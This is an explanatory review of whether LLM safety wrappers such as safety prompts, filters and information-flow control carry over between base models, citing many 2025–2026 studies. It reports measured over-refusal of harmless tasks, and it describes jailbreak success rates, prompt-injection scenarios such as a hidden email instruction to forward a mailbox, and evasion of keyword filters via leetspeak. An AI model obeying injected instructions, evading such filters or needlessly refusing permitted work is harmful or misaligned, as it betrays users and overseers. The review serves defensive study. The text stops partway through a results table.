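# Testing whether an LLM safety wrapper helps across different base models

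## What does it mean to say that a safety wrapper works on any model?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more text. Chat assistants and agents both run on language models; agents are programs that let a model take actions such as sending email or buying things. How a model responds depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most organisations that build products on language models rent access to a model or download one, and never change its weights. Any safety they want beyond what the developer trained in has to come from the software they put around the model.

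The *base model* is the language model inside such a system, with its weights unchanged. A *wrapper* is anything a builder adds around the base model without changing those weights. Papers also use the terms scaffold, harness or guardrail. Base models go out of date quickly, so a wrapper that still worked on the next one would save builders from redoing the safety work. This is why the term "model-agnostic" now appears regularly in titles and abstracts. But the term can refer to at least six different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

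### The parts of a wrapped system

In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) built one of the simplest possible wrapped systems around a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. When a user sends a request u, the system puts safety instructions s in front of it, and the frozen base model f produces a reply, r = f(s, u). A separate classifier then estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful. If that probability reaches a threshold, the user gets a stock refusal instead of r.

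This system contains two of the main kinds of wrapper. A *safety prompt* is text that tells the base model how to behave; one of Abdulkadir's tells it not to play along when a user asks it to pretend to be an unsafe system. A *filter* is a separate program that can block a request or a reply. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the base model, and an output filter, like Abdulkadir's classifier, checks the reply before it reaches the user. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, also includes filters that work while the model is generating its reply.

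A third kind is a program that makes several model calls for one request. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called EvoSafety. It finds the two attacks most similar to the request in a memory bank of past attacks and passes them to a small auxiliary model. That model writes a safety text fitted to the request, and EvoSafety puts this text in front of the request before the base model answers. EvoSafety can also run as an input filter, which blocks a request if the safety text looks likely to make the base model refuse.

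These designs depend on the base model to very different degrees. A safety prompt works only through the base model. Zhang and colleagues describe their prompt mode as a way to activate safeguards that the model already has, so it presumably helps less when those safeguards are poor. An ordinary input filter gives the same result for a request whichever model it protects. An output filter also applies the same rule to every model, but the replies it checks differ.

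Whether a wrapper can work on a model also depends on access to that model. An *open* model has weights that anyone can download, as with Mistral-7B or Meta's Llama models. A *closed* model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, runs on servers its provider controls, and outsiders send text and get text back. A filter that reads a model's internal activity therefore cannot attach to a closed model.

The usual measure of safety is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attacks that produce a harmful result, so a lower ASR is safer. Abdulkadir tested the *bare model*, meaning the base model without the wrapper, with 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. Forty-nine worked, for an ASR of 98%. With the output filter on, 45 worked, for an ASR of 90%.

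*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) built a wrapper based on keyword rules and had to write exceptions for phrases like "kill a process", which means stopping a computer program. Any table of ASRs should also include over-refusal rates, because a wrapper that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

The test also needs a *judge* to decide which replies count as harmful. The judge is often another language model, and sometimes a classifier or a keyword rule. Abdulkadir used one classifier as both the output filter and the judge, and points out that any harmful reply the classifier misses gets through the filter and is then counted as safe.

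### What the usual evidence looks like

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) make a typical claim that a wrapper is model-agnostic in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They write that "the same guardrail can shield multiple LLM agents", without access to the agents' weights or training data, and their abstract extends this to any AI model.

The guardrail ReGuard borrows from control engineering. It scores each action the agent proposes by how close the world would come to failure afterward, assuming the best available recovery, whereas most guardrails check whether an output looks harmful. In the driving tests, failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. If the score is above zero, the action goes ahead; otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

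Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard with a Llama model of one billion parameters. They then attached it to three agents, each steering a simulated car past two obstacles: the same one-billion Llama, a three-billion one and an eight-billion one. On all three, ReGuard gave a higher success rate than the bare agent or any rival guardrail in the comparison. In a further test the eight-billion Llama played a human driver, and ReGuard gave advice only when the driver's intended move looked unsafe. The results come in the layout that most papers in this field use, bare against wrapped:

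| Simulated driver | Failure rate, bare | Failure rate with ReGuard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special persona | 54.7% | 25.4% | −29.3 points |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | −10.7 points |

Both rows use the same base model as the driver. Only the instructions describing the driver's temperament differ, yet the gain shrinks by nearly two thirds. If changing the persona can reduce the gain that much, changing the model could too.

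Whether a wrapper appears to work also depends on which score the table reports. In the three-agent test, one rival to ReGuard was a monitor in the style of Llama Guard, a well-known safety classifier, that stops the car when it detects danger. It had the lowest failure rate, because a halted simulation cannot crash, but its success rate was no better than that of the bare agents. A wrapper that steers the car also adds its own driving skill to the result. ReGuard steering alone reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, so a good result on a weak agent may owe more to ReGuard's driving than to the agent.

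The result is still decent evidence about three models from one family in one simulation. The extension to "any AI model" rests instead on compatibility, since ReGuard reads a text description of the scene and a proposed action, and any agent can supply both.

Other papers use *model-agnostic* in different senses. Khan and colleagues use it in their title to describe a wrapper that works from outside the model, and they caution in their key findings that the results do not establish a general safety improvement. Zhang and colleagues define their defence for an arbitrary new model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests the claim more directly than most. Its method, LADE, extracts a safety signal from one model and uses it to protect another, and the paper tests all 36 pairings of six source models with six protected ones. Accuracy across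 different models was comparable to accuracy within the same model, which is good evidence that the signal transfers among those six. However, this accuracy measures how well LADE classifies requests, and does not by itself give the change in ASR on each model.

### Six claims under one word

The *panel* is the set of base models on which someone tests a wrapper. With that term in place, "this wrapper is model-agnostic" can mean any of the following:

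1. Builders can attach the wrapper to any model.
2. It helps on average over the panel.
3. It helps every model on the panel.
4. It helps all models equally.
5. It will help a model that nobody has tested yet.
6. Some property of the system holds by construction, whatever the model does.

The first claim is about interfaces and the last is about proof. Claims 2 to 5 are all about one quantity, the *effect* of the wrapper on a model. For model m, on the same test items,

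d_m = (score with the wrapper) − (score of the bare model).

When the score is ASR, a negative d_m means the wrapper made the model safer. (For a score where higher is better, flip the signs below.) Written out for a panel of k models, the claims become:

- Claim 2, help on average: (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k) / k < 0.
- Claim 3, help for every model: d_m < 0 for each m on the panel.
- Claim 4, equal help: d_1 = d_2 = … = d_k, with the common value below zero.
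- Claim 5, help for an untested model: d_new < 0, where "new" is a model outside the panel.

If a wrapper helps every model equally, then it helps every model, and if it helps every model, then it helps on average. Neither implication holds in reverse. No other claim on the list implies claim 5, because results for four models give no information about a fifth unless we assume something about how the models are related.

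An invented panel shows how far apart the claims can come. Suppose a wrapper gives these results:

| Model | Bare ASR | Wrapped ASR | d_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| B | 25% | 17% | −8 |
| C | 6% | 5% | −1 |
| D | 4% | 7% | +3 |

The mean effect is −4 points, so claim 2 holds for this panel, and a paper could truthfully report that the wrapper cuts ASR by four points on average across four models. Claim 3 fails because model D got worse, and claim 4 fails because the effects range from −10 to +3. Claim 5 is undecided because the average doesn't show whether the next model will behave like A or like D. Anyone whose product runs on model D would be better off without the wrapper, but they can't tell that from the average.

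In the six-model test by Khan and colleagues, the safety wrapper's effect on the unsafe rate ranged across models from a 6.6-point decrease to a 0.9-point increase, with a mean decrease of 2.8 points.

### What each claim needs by way of evidence

Establishing Claim 1, that the wrapper attaches to any model, requires a list of what the wrapper needs from the base model, such as text in and text out, a place for a system prompt, token probabilities or internal activations. It also requires a demonstration that the wrapper runs on models that meet the list, but no safety scores. The claim is not trivial, since Wang and colleagues complain that many guardrails do not adapt readily to other language models, and "any model" often means any model that exposes the right internals. Showing that a wrapper attaches to a model does not show that it helps, because even a wrapper that only inserts a blank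 line before each request would attach to any model.

Testing claim 2, that the wrapper helps on average, requires bare and wrapped scores for every model on the panel, using the same items and the same judge. The result applies only to that panel, so how meaningful it is depends on why those models were chosen. In the invented panel, dropping model A changes the mean from −4 to −2, and keeping only C and D changes it to +1, which means the same wrapper does harm on average.

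Claim 3, that the wrapper helps every model, needs evidence for each model, and a good average is not enough. The claim gets harder to support as the panel grows, because each added model could be an exception. A small drop on a small test may also be chance. On a fixed set of replies, a filter that blocks at a harm probability of 0.5 must block everything that a filter set at 0.8 blocks, so its ASR should be no higher. Yet in Abdulkadir's test on 50 requests for malware, the ASR was 44% with the 0.5 threshold and 38% with the 0.8 threshold, probably because the model wrote new replies for each configuration. A difference of three replies in fifty is weak evidence, and many published values of d_m are no larger than that.

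Claim 4, equal help, requires comparing the effects with each other. A difference between models in the size or direction of the effect is an *interaction*, and the claim is that no interaction is large enough to matter. Testing this requires first choosing the scale on which effects should be equal. Suppose an input filter blocks half of all attacks, regardless of whether a particular model would fall for them. A bare ASR of 40% drops to 20%, an effect of −20 points. A bare ASR of 4% drops to 2%, an effect of −2 points. In general, if the bare ASR is a_m and the filter blocks a share b of attacks, then d_m = −b × a_m. The filter halves the risk on both models, but its effect in points is ten times larger on one than on the other because the safer model had less *headroom*, meaning room for its score to improve. Claim 4 is therefore very unlikely to hold in percentage points for any panel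 with varied bare scores, and a paper that means "equal in proportion" should write that.

Claim 5 is the one most buyers care about, and tables of results support it least. Supporting it requires tests on at least a few models that the wrapper's builders first used after they had finished building, because results on a model used for tuning don't show how the wrapper will perform on a new one. The claim also needs to specify which new models it covers, whether that is the next release from the same company, any open model of similar size, or any model at all. It also needs a range for the result on one further model, which requires different statistics from a range for the average. A result such as "works on all six we tried" is encouraging, but six models from two or three families are far from six independent trials.

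### Guarantees that come from the design

Claim 6 differs from the others because testing can refute it but cannot establish it. It rests on an argument about how the system works. For example, if a filter can only block a request or pass it on unchanged, adding it cannot raise the expected ASR on a fixed set of single requests. So d_m is zero or below for every current or future model, apart from random variation in the replies. By the same argument, the filter cannot reduce over-refusal. A safety prompt has no such guarantee, because it changes what the model reads, and a model may react to that in any way.

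More ambitious guarantees exist for agents, where the threat is *prompt injection*. Someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent obeys it when it was only supposed to read the text. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a leading defence of this type. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how a privileged model writes a program that carries out the user's task and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads that data and can only return values, not call tools. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, and ordinary program code checks this before a sensitive tool call goes ahead.

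*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a related system, FIDES, tracks information flow. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger.

1. The agent calls a tool that fetches the emails. The tool marks their text as untrusted.
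2. FIDES stores the text in a variable. The main model sees the variable's name and none of its contents.
3. The main model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, also with the untrusted mark.
4. The main model requests a call to the messaging tool, with the colleague as recipient and the second variable as the message.
5. Ordinary code checks the marks. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from a context with only trusted text in it, so under a policy that allows untrusted message bodies the call goes through.

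If the main model had opened the emails in its own context, everything it wrote afterwards would have been marked untrusted, and the code would have blocked the send. The guarantee comes from a deliberately pessimistic rule that a model's output inherits the most restrictive mark of anything the model has read. The check is therefore the same for every model, and nobody has to predict whether a particular one would obey the injection.

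The model can still affect whether the agent completes its task. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted injections. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. (AgentDojo's own scoring counted three in the last case, which the researchers reclassified after reading them.) Task completion depended more on the model, because it has to plan around variables that it cannot read. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

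Garby and colleagues go further and prove their property in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their theorem makes no assumptions about how the language model replies, so it applies to every model. They then used this approach to build a banking agent and ran it with three models. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Without attacks, the agent completed 75% of tasks with GPT-5.2, 75% with Qwen3.7-plus and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5. There were only 16 distinct tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 points and the gap may be noise. They also reran CaMeL with two models. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of tasks with either model, compared with about 70% with the checks off. The policy limited task completion, and a better model did not improve it.

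*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. It proposes restricting the agent so that once it has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. This restriction necessarily blocks some useful tasks, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file.

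A guarantee of this kind is also conditional, and the conditions belong in the claim:

- The marks must be correct. Outside data that a tool wrongly marks as trusted passes every check. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted each data field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, which gives a clean baseline but is knowledge that no real deployment has in advance.
- The policies must be correct too. *SPA* (2026), which describes another system in this line, notes that when each tool has its own detailed policy, the guarantee depends on every one of those policies being correct and complete.
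- FIDES assumes that the user, the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the language model itself are trustworthy. A model that blunders in a fully trusted context can still send money to the wrong person.
- The property has a definite scope. FIDES stops direct flows of secret data. An observer may still infer something from which tools the agent calls, and leaks through timing fall outside the analysis.
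- The code must do what the design describes. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL's tracking missed flows of data that it should have caught.

The two successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built show where the wrapper's scope ends. In both, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced its contents. The agent was allowed to treat untrusted data as trusted when a task required it, and it did so here. No rule about where data came from can distinguish a real bill from a forged one in the same place.

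A rule that is identical for every model still acts on different events with each one. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents share a memory, found that the same gate, with the same decision rule, fired less often with Claude than with open models, possibly because a model's earlier behaviour changes the text that later reaches the gate. The paper calls safety that comes only from the model's own behaviour "borrowed protection", since swapping the model may remove it but would not remove a gate in the application's own code.

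Most wrappers labelled model-agnostic make no claim of this sixth kind. Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee that ReGuard will always enforce safety, which is normal for a system that learned its behaviour from data. The guarantees that do exist cover a particular threat. CaMeL and FIDES restrict what untrusted data can do, and FIDES treats the user's own messages as trusted. When the user asks for malware, the proof offers no protection, and the ASR depends entirely on the base model and its other wrappers.

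## Does a wrapper tuned on one model help others?

The quality of a wrapper without a guarantee comes from tuning. The builder tries a prompt or rule on a model, reads the failures, edits the prompt or rule, and tries again. A *development model* is any model the builder uses during this work, and a *held-out model* is one the builder first runs after finalizing the wrapper. Tuning may capture something general about harmful requests, in which case the wrapper also helps held-out models. But if it fits the wrapper to behavior specific to the development model, the gain shrinks or disappears on other models.

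Two studies from 2026 examine this question in some depth. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, transferred a very simple wrapper among 82 models from 24 providers. Khan and colleagues built a much more elaborate wrapper, Enmo Safety, and revised it over four rounds on a growing set of models.

### Measuring how alike two models are

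Helm and colleagues started from the idea that a defence chosen for one model should work best on models that behave like it. They needed a measure of likeness that works on closed models, so it uses only the text of the replies:

1. Send every model the same m queries. The full set had 2,622, mostly the last messages of multi-turn jailbreaks, with 254 harmless requests among them.
2. Turn each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate small model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
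3. If a model answers a query more than once, average its lists. Call the result μ_aj for model a and query j.
4. For models a and b, measure how far apart μ_aj and μ_bj lie on each query, and combine the m distances into one:

D(a, b) = √( (1/m) × Σ_j ‖μ_aj − μ_bj‖² )

If there are only two queries, and the replies of models a and b are 0.6 apart on one and 0.8 apart on the other, then D = √((0.36 + 0.64)/2), or about 0.71. An optional last step places all the models on a map with a few dimensions, so that distances on the map match D as closely as possible.

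The calculation doesn't label replies as safe or harmful. A refusal reads very differently from a set of harmful instructions, so models that refuse different requests end up far apart on the map, but so do models that differ only in style. Even so, Helm and colleagues could predict a model's ASR from the ASRs of its neighbours, and a map made only from the harmless requests worked about as well as one made from a typical category of harmful requests.

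### Moving an example refusal from model to model

The wrapper in this study is a single example, placed before the user's request, that consists of another harmful request and a model's refusal of it. Helm and colleagues collected 220 such examples, 20 for each of 11 kinds of harm, from the replies of five models with low attack success rates (ASRs). For each of 23 development models, they tried all 220 examples on 99 attacks and kept the one that gave the lowest ASR. They then gave each selected example to 30 randomly drawn models and ran 550 attacks on each model. The analysis covers the 51 models outside the development set that received at least three of the selected examples.

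Two judges scored every reply. A keyword judge counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains one of 30 refusal phrases or is nearly empty. The second judge, GPT-4o-mini, assesses whether the reply gave substantive help. On bare models, the mean attack success rate was 51% under the keyword judge and 23% under GPT-4o-mini.

A borrowed example helped less as distance increased. Helm and colleagues sorted the transfers into ten bins by distance D and found that the rank correlation between distance and the drop in ASR was −0.88 under the keyword judge and −0.82 under GPT-4o-mini. A value of −1 would mean that the benefit shrinks from each bin to the next. Averaging within bins hides the scatter between individual models, so distance probably predicts a single transfer much less accurately. The result also depends on which version of the distance is used. On a two-dimensional map,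 the correlation under the keyword judge was only −0.44 and could be due to chance.

A builder with a new model to protect has to choose which development model's winning example to borrow. Thirty of the 51 models had a development model from the same provider. On those 30, borrowing from the nearest development model cut ASR by 32.7 points under the keyword judge and 22.1 under GPT-4o-mini, while borrowing from a same-provider model cut it by 28.6 and 21.2. Across all 51 models, the nearest model's example beat a random development model's by 3.8 points under the keyword judge and 1.4 under GPT-4o-mini. All four of the nearest model's advantages are statistically significant, but the two under GPT-4o-mini are small.

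Under the keyword judge, examples chosen using a random development model or one from the same provider as the target did not do statistically better than untuned examples, drawn at random from the pool of 220. Under GPT-4o-mini, examples chosen using a random development model did slightly better than untuned ones. So most of the 32.7 points came from having any example refusal in the prompt. Searching the pool on another model added little unless that model behaved like the target.

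Helm and colleagues also asked how many development models a builder needs. They used a clustering method that picks k models so that every other model is as close as possible to one of the picks. Under the keyword judge, the nearest-model rule with three picks kept 93% of the ASR reduction it achieved with all 23 models. Under GPT-4o-mini, it kept 99%. Both percentages are based on the 15 models that received every winning example.

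This result may show the value of a small, well-chosen panel, but it may also reflect how similar the models are. When Helm and colleagues clustered the population, 67 of the 82 models fell into one group, so most of them behave alike on these queries. One example was the best choice for about 40% of the target models. Giving every model the single best example would have cut ASR by 28.2 points under the keyword judge, compared with 27.6 for matching each model to its nearest neighbour. The two approaches tied under the GPT-4o-mini judge. A builder can't know in advance which example will work best, but finding a good example still seems to matter more than finding the right model to tune on, as Helm and colleagues also conclude.

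The wrapper also made the models much less helpful. With their own best examples in place, the development models complied with 41% of harmless requests under the keyword judge, down from 73%, and 47% under GPT-4o-mini, down from 68%. On attacks not used in tuning, the fall in ASR and the rise in over-refusal roughly cancelled, with a net gain of 2 points under one judge and −2 under the other. The effect that transferred between models was therefore largely a greater tendency to refuse. This weakens the case for the wrapper more than the case for the nearest-model rule, because over-refusal was about the same whichever rule was used to pick the example.

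### Four rounds of tuning on Enmo Safety

Khan and colleagues' wrapper has four parts. Keyword rules give each request a risk score. The system prompt includes safety guidance, with extra text for each rule that matched. An output guard replaces step-by-step answers to high-risk requests with a refusal. *Spotlighting* puts untrusted text, such as a customer's message, between tags and tells the model to treat it as data.

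An automatic loop did the tuning. The base model ran on a set of prompts, a second model read up to eight of the failures and proposed one edit, and a program scored the edit on a separate development set. The edit survived only if harm did not rise, refusals of harmless prompts rose little or not at all, and at least one of them improved. In the first round the base model was always Claude Haiku 4.5. Khan and colleagues then measured the unsafe rate, the share of attack items that ended in harm or an obeyed injection, on Haiku and on GPT-5.3-Codex:

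| Round | Haiku 4.5, bare | Haiku 4.5, wrapped | GPT-5.3-Codex, bare | GPT-5.3-Codex, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tuned on Haiku only | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| 2: acceptance test on both models | 3.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 3: corrected judge, untouched items | 2.8% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

In round 1 the loop made eleven distinct proposals, and two survived, both aimed at over-refusal. Without a wrapper, Haiku had refused 78% of harmless agent tasks, often saying that it couldn't run tools. One new clause barred refusals on general grounds of legality or terms of service for requests outside a list of serious harms. The other instructed the model to treat the listed tools and accounts as available in a sandbox. On Haiku, refusals of harmless agent tasks fell to 72%. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%, with new failures that included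 physical harm and adult content. Successful injections fell from 24% to 16%, too little to offset that increase.

The clauses failed on GPT-5.3-Codex because they work as permissions. Haiku was too cautious, so the permissions could remove some needless refusals. GPT-5.3-Codex had refused none of the harmless prompts, so they could only remove correct refusals. The wrapper also caused a problem on Haiku. The list of serious harms left out misinformation, and with the wrapper on, Haiku wrote persuasive false political posts that it had refused to write without it. The acceptance test missed both problems because it was never run on GPT-5.3-Codex and no misinformation prompt had failed in the tuning set.

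For round 2, Khan and colleagues completed the list of harms, added permissive text only when the rules detected no sign of danger, and rejected any edit that raised harm on either model. The resulting wrapper, v12, removed all measured harm on Haiku but raised refusals of harmless agent tasks from 42% to 62%. GPT-5.3-Codex still did slightly worse with it than with no wrapper.

A review of the remaining failures then showed that the judge had wrongly scored GPT-5.3-Codex as obeying an instruction hidden in a document when its one-sentence summaries only mentioned the instruction. With a corrected judge and 290 items not used in any earlier step, GPT-5.3-Codex obeyed no injections with or without the wrapper, so much of the earlier injection gap was a scoring error. The unchanged v12 was at least as safe as no wrapper on both models, and it cut GPT-5.3-Codex's refusals of harmless prompts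 from 13.3% to 5.3%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Round 3 used these 290 new items but no new models. GPT-5.3-Codex had been part of the acceptance test since round 2, which makes it a development model. Round 3 therefore tests whether the wrapper carries over to new requests, but provides little evidence about new models.

### The six-model test

Round 4 supplied the new models. Khan and colleagues ran v12 on Haiku 4.5 and five others, with 225 fresh attack items for each:

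| Model | Bare | Full wrapper (v12) | Change, in points | Spotlighting only | p, bare against full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 7.1% | −5.8 | 11.6% | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 3.6% | −6.6 | 9.8% | 0.036 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.4% | −0.9 | 4.0% | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 | 4.0% | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.9% | −3.1 | 1.8% | 0.210 |
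| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.9% | +0.9 | 2.7% | 0.648 |

With the wrapper, the unsafe rate fell by 3.1 points on Haiku 4.5, the development model, and by an average of 2.7 points on the five held-out models. There is therefore little sign that the wrapper works especially well on the model it was tuned on. However, the two largest falls were on the two models with the highest unsafe rates to begin with.

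The evidence for any single model is weak. Each cell comes from one run, and one attack item moves a rate by 0.4 points, so the rise on GLM-5.3 Flash amounts to two items. Two of the eighteen paired tests were significant, with no correction for multiple testing. If the wrapper did nothing, about one of the eighteen would still come out significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

Spotlighting adds the least overhead of any part of the wrapper and involves no tuning. On its own, it eliminated every successful injection on all six models. It also reduced the overall unsafe rate on every model, which the full wrapper did not, though only by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Spotlighting works by marking untrusted text, so it can't help when the user is the one asking for something harmful. Most of the improvement on MAI Code and Gemma must therefore have come from the rest of the wrapper.

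The wrapper's benefit most likely comes from its safety prompt. In round 3, Khan and colleagues replaced the prompt with two sentences whenever the keyword rules found nothing suspicious, and GPT-5.3-Codex then carried out harmful agent tasks that it had refused under the full text. The rules look much less useful. They flagged 38.7% of the attack items, but in all twelve comparisons, the models handled flagged attacks no more safely than unflagged ones. This doesn't prove that the rules are useless, since the flagged attacks may have been harder to begin with. But the rules are easy to evade. Writing attacks in leetspeak, with digits in place of letters, cut the flagged share to 0.4%.

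Attacks that evaded the wrapper's rules also led some models to complete more harmful tasks than they did without the wrapper. When no rule fired, the wrapper added a clause saying that it had detected no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. On 25 harmful agent tasks with attacks in leetspeak, Haiku 5.5 completed 16% with the wrapper and none without it, while MAI Code completed 28% with it and 12% without it. Both gaps are four tasks. Rewording the clause removed most of this increase, but rewording or deleting it also raised refusals of harmless tool tasks on all four models in that test, by 4 to 28 percentage points.

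### What tuning contributed

In both studies, the generic parts carried over best. Almost any example refusal lowered ASR across the population that Helm and colleagues tested, and spotlighting stopped injections on every model in the six-model test. Choosing among examples on a different model improved results by a few points at most. The clauses that the Enmo loop wrote in response to Haiku's failures made results worse on GPT-5.3-Codex until the researchers included that model in the tuning.

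In each case, the tuned text also shifted the balance between refusing and helping. The example refusals pushed models towards refusing, and the Enmo clauses pushed them towards complying. Whether a push helps depends on how readily the model refuses without it, which varies from model to model. Behavioural distance might flag a bad match with little effort, but Helm and colleagues tested only example refusals, so their measure may not catch a permissive clause that makes a model worse.

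### Transfers that worked, and some that did not

The best transfer result so far is for agents. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to repeatedly rewrite the entire program around an agent, including its prompts, planning steps and checks on tool calls, and kept only versions that preserved most of the agent's ability to do its job. On a benchmark of 560 attacked tasks, GPT-4o-mini was the only model the agent ran on during development. The chosen wrapper cut successful injections on that model from 282 to 17. The same wrapper, unchanged, cut them from 180 to 5 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and the agent completed 355 tasks under attack, up from 341. Three other wrappers from the same search left between 5 and 15 successful attacks on Qwen, so the transfer was not limited to the chosen wrapper.

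The main reservation is that the search had already used the 560 tasks to score its candidates, so only the model was new. Spotlighting also looked less impressive in the same test, reducing successful injections only from 282 to 263 on GPT-4o-mini and from 180 to 159 on Qwen.

In *SHE*, Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026) also found that a tuned wrapper helped other models. They tuned a system prompt, rules, a memory of past failures and tool policies on DeepSeek-V3.2, then applied this wrapper unchanged to Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. The models were safer with it than with no defence. It is less clear that the tuning caused this improvement. On DeepSeek, the hand-written version they started from had already cut ASR from 34.6% to 8.6%, and tuning lowered it to 5.5%, so nearly nine tenths of the reduction came before tuning. Comparing the tuned wrapper with no defence therefore mostly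 tests whether the hand-written version transfers.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a simple defence that rewrites the characters of a prompt before the model sees it, using rules learned by evolutionary search. It reports that the defence transfers across 33 open models without retraining. This is plausible because the method attacks the surface form of a jailbreak and relies less on the model's judgement.

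Where a defence does rely on the model's judgement, transfer can go badly. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, tuned a prompt that asks a model to spot injections in student essays, using GPT-4.1-mini as the development model. They tested it on 143 real essays in which students had hidden instructions to raise their grade:

| Model | Attacks caught, starting prompt | Attacks caught, tuned prompt |
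|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (development model) | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |

The tuned prompt helped every model, but GPT-4.1-nano still missed 85% of attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to weaker models, but another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the cause. Four rounds of tuning on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite produced a prompt that caught 89% of attacks on that model, while a prompt tuned for four rounds on GPT-4.1-mini caught 21%. Part of that gap is a difference in strictness, because the prompt tuned on Gemini also wrongly flagged 19% of honest essays and the one tuned on GPT-4.1-mini flagged none.

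Studies that measured accuracy rather than safety also found mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took system prompts optimised for one model on a language-inference test and gave them to other models. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, and most transfers either were neutral or lowered accuracy. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) did the same with chess puzzles and found better results. Of 49 transfers between models, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.

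Wrappers that nobody tuned can also behave differently from one model to the next, so poor transfer isn't always due to tuning. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried off-the-shelf defences on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A reminder to refuse harmful requests cut ASR by 40 points on both. Having the model paraphrase each request before answering it cut ASR from 45% to 5% on Llama, while ASR on Mistral rose from 50% to 60%. With 20 prompts per model, the rise on Mistral is two extra successes, too few to mean anything by themselves. The drop on Llama is too large to be luck, but part of it may be a scoring error, because the judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes, and most of the missed refusals came from Llama.

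## How much does the effect of a fixed wrapper differ between models?

Measuring how much a wrapper's effect differs between models requires keeping the wrapper unchanged and using enough items to distinguish a gap of a few points from noise. Gringras (2026) ran such a test in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using six models from six companies, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses.

The wrappers in this study are general-purpose programs for building agents, not safety products, although one includes a critic that checks for unsafe answers. The study is therefore good evidence of how much one wrapper's effect can vary between models, but weaker evidence of how well safety wrappers work.

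### One direct call and three scaffolds

Each model answered largely the same items in four ways:

- **Direct call.** The model gets the benchmark's instructions and the question, and answers once. This is the bare model.
- **ReAct.** The prompt tells the model to alternate between written thoughts and actions for up to five rounds. The available actions are a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad. A new round starts only after the model uses a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the logged runs, so ReAct usually amounted to one call with different instructions.
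- **Critic.** The model drafts an answer. The same model, under a second prompt, checks the draft for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model may then revise its draft once.
- **Map-reduce.** The model breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original. A final call, the reducer, gets the original question and the workers' answers, and gives the final answer.

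Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it answers questions about people in a short passage. TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. In the sycophancy set, users describe themselves and their views and then ask for an opinion, and the safe answer is the one that doesn't simply agree with them. The fourth benchmark mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and tests whether the model refuses only the harmful ones. Each score is the share of safe responses, so a positive effect is an improvement, unlike with ASR.

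| Model | Direct call | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
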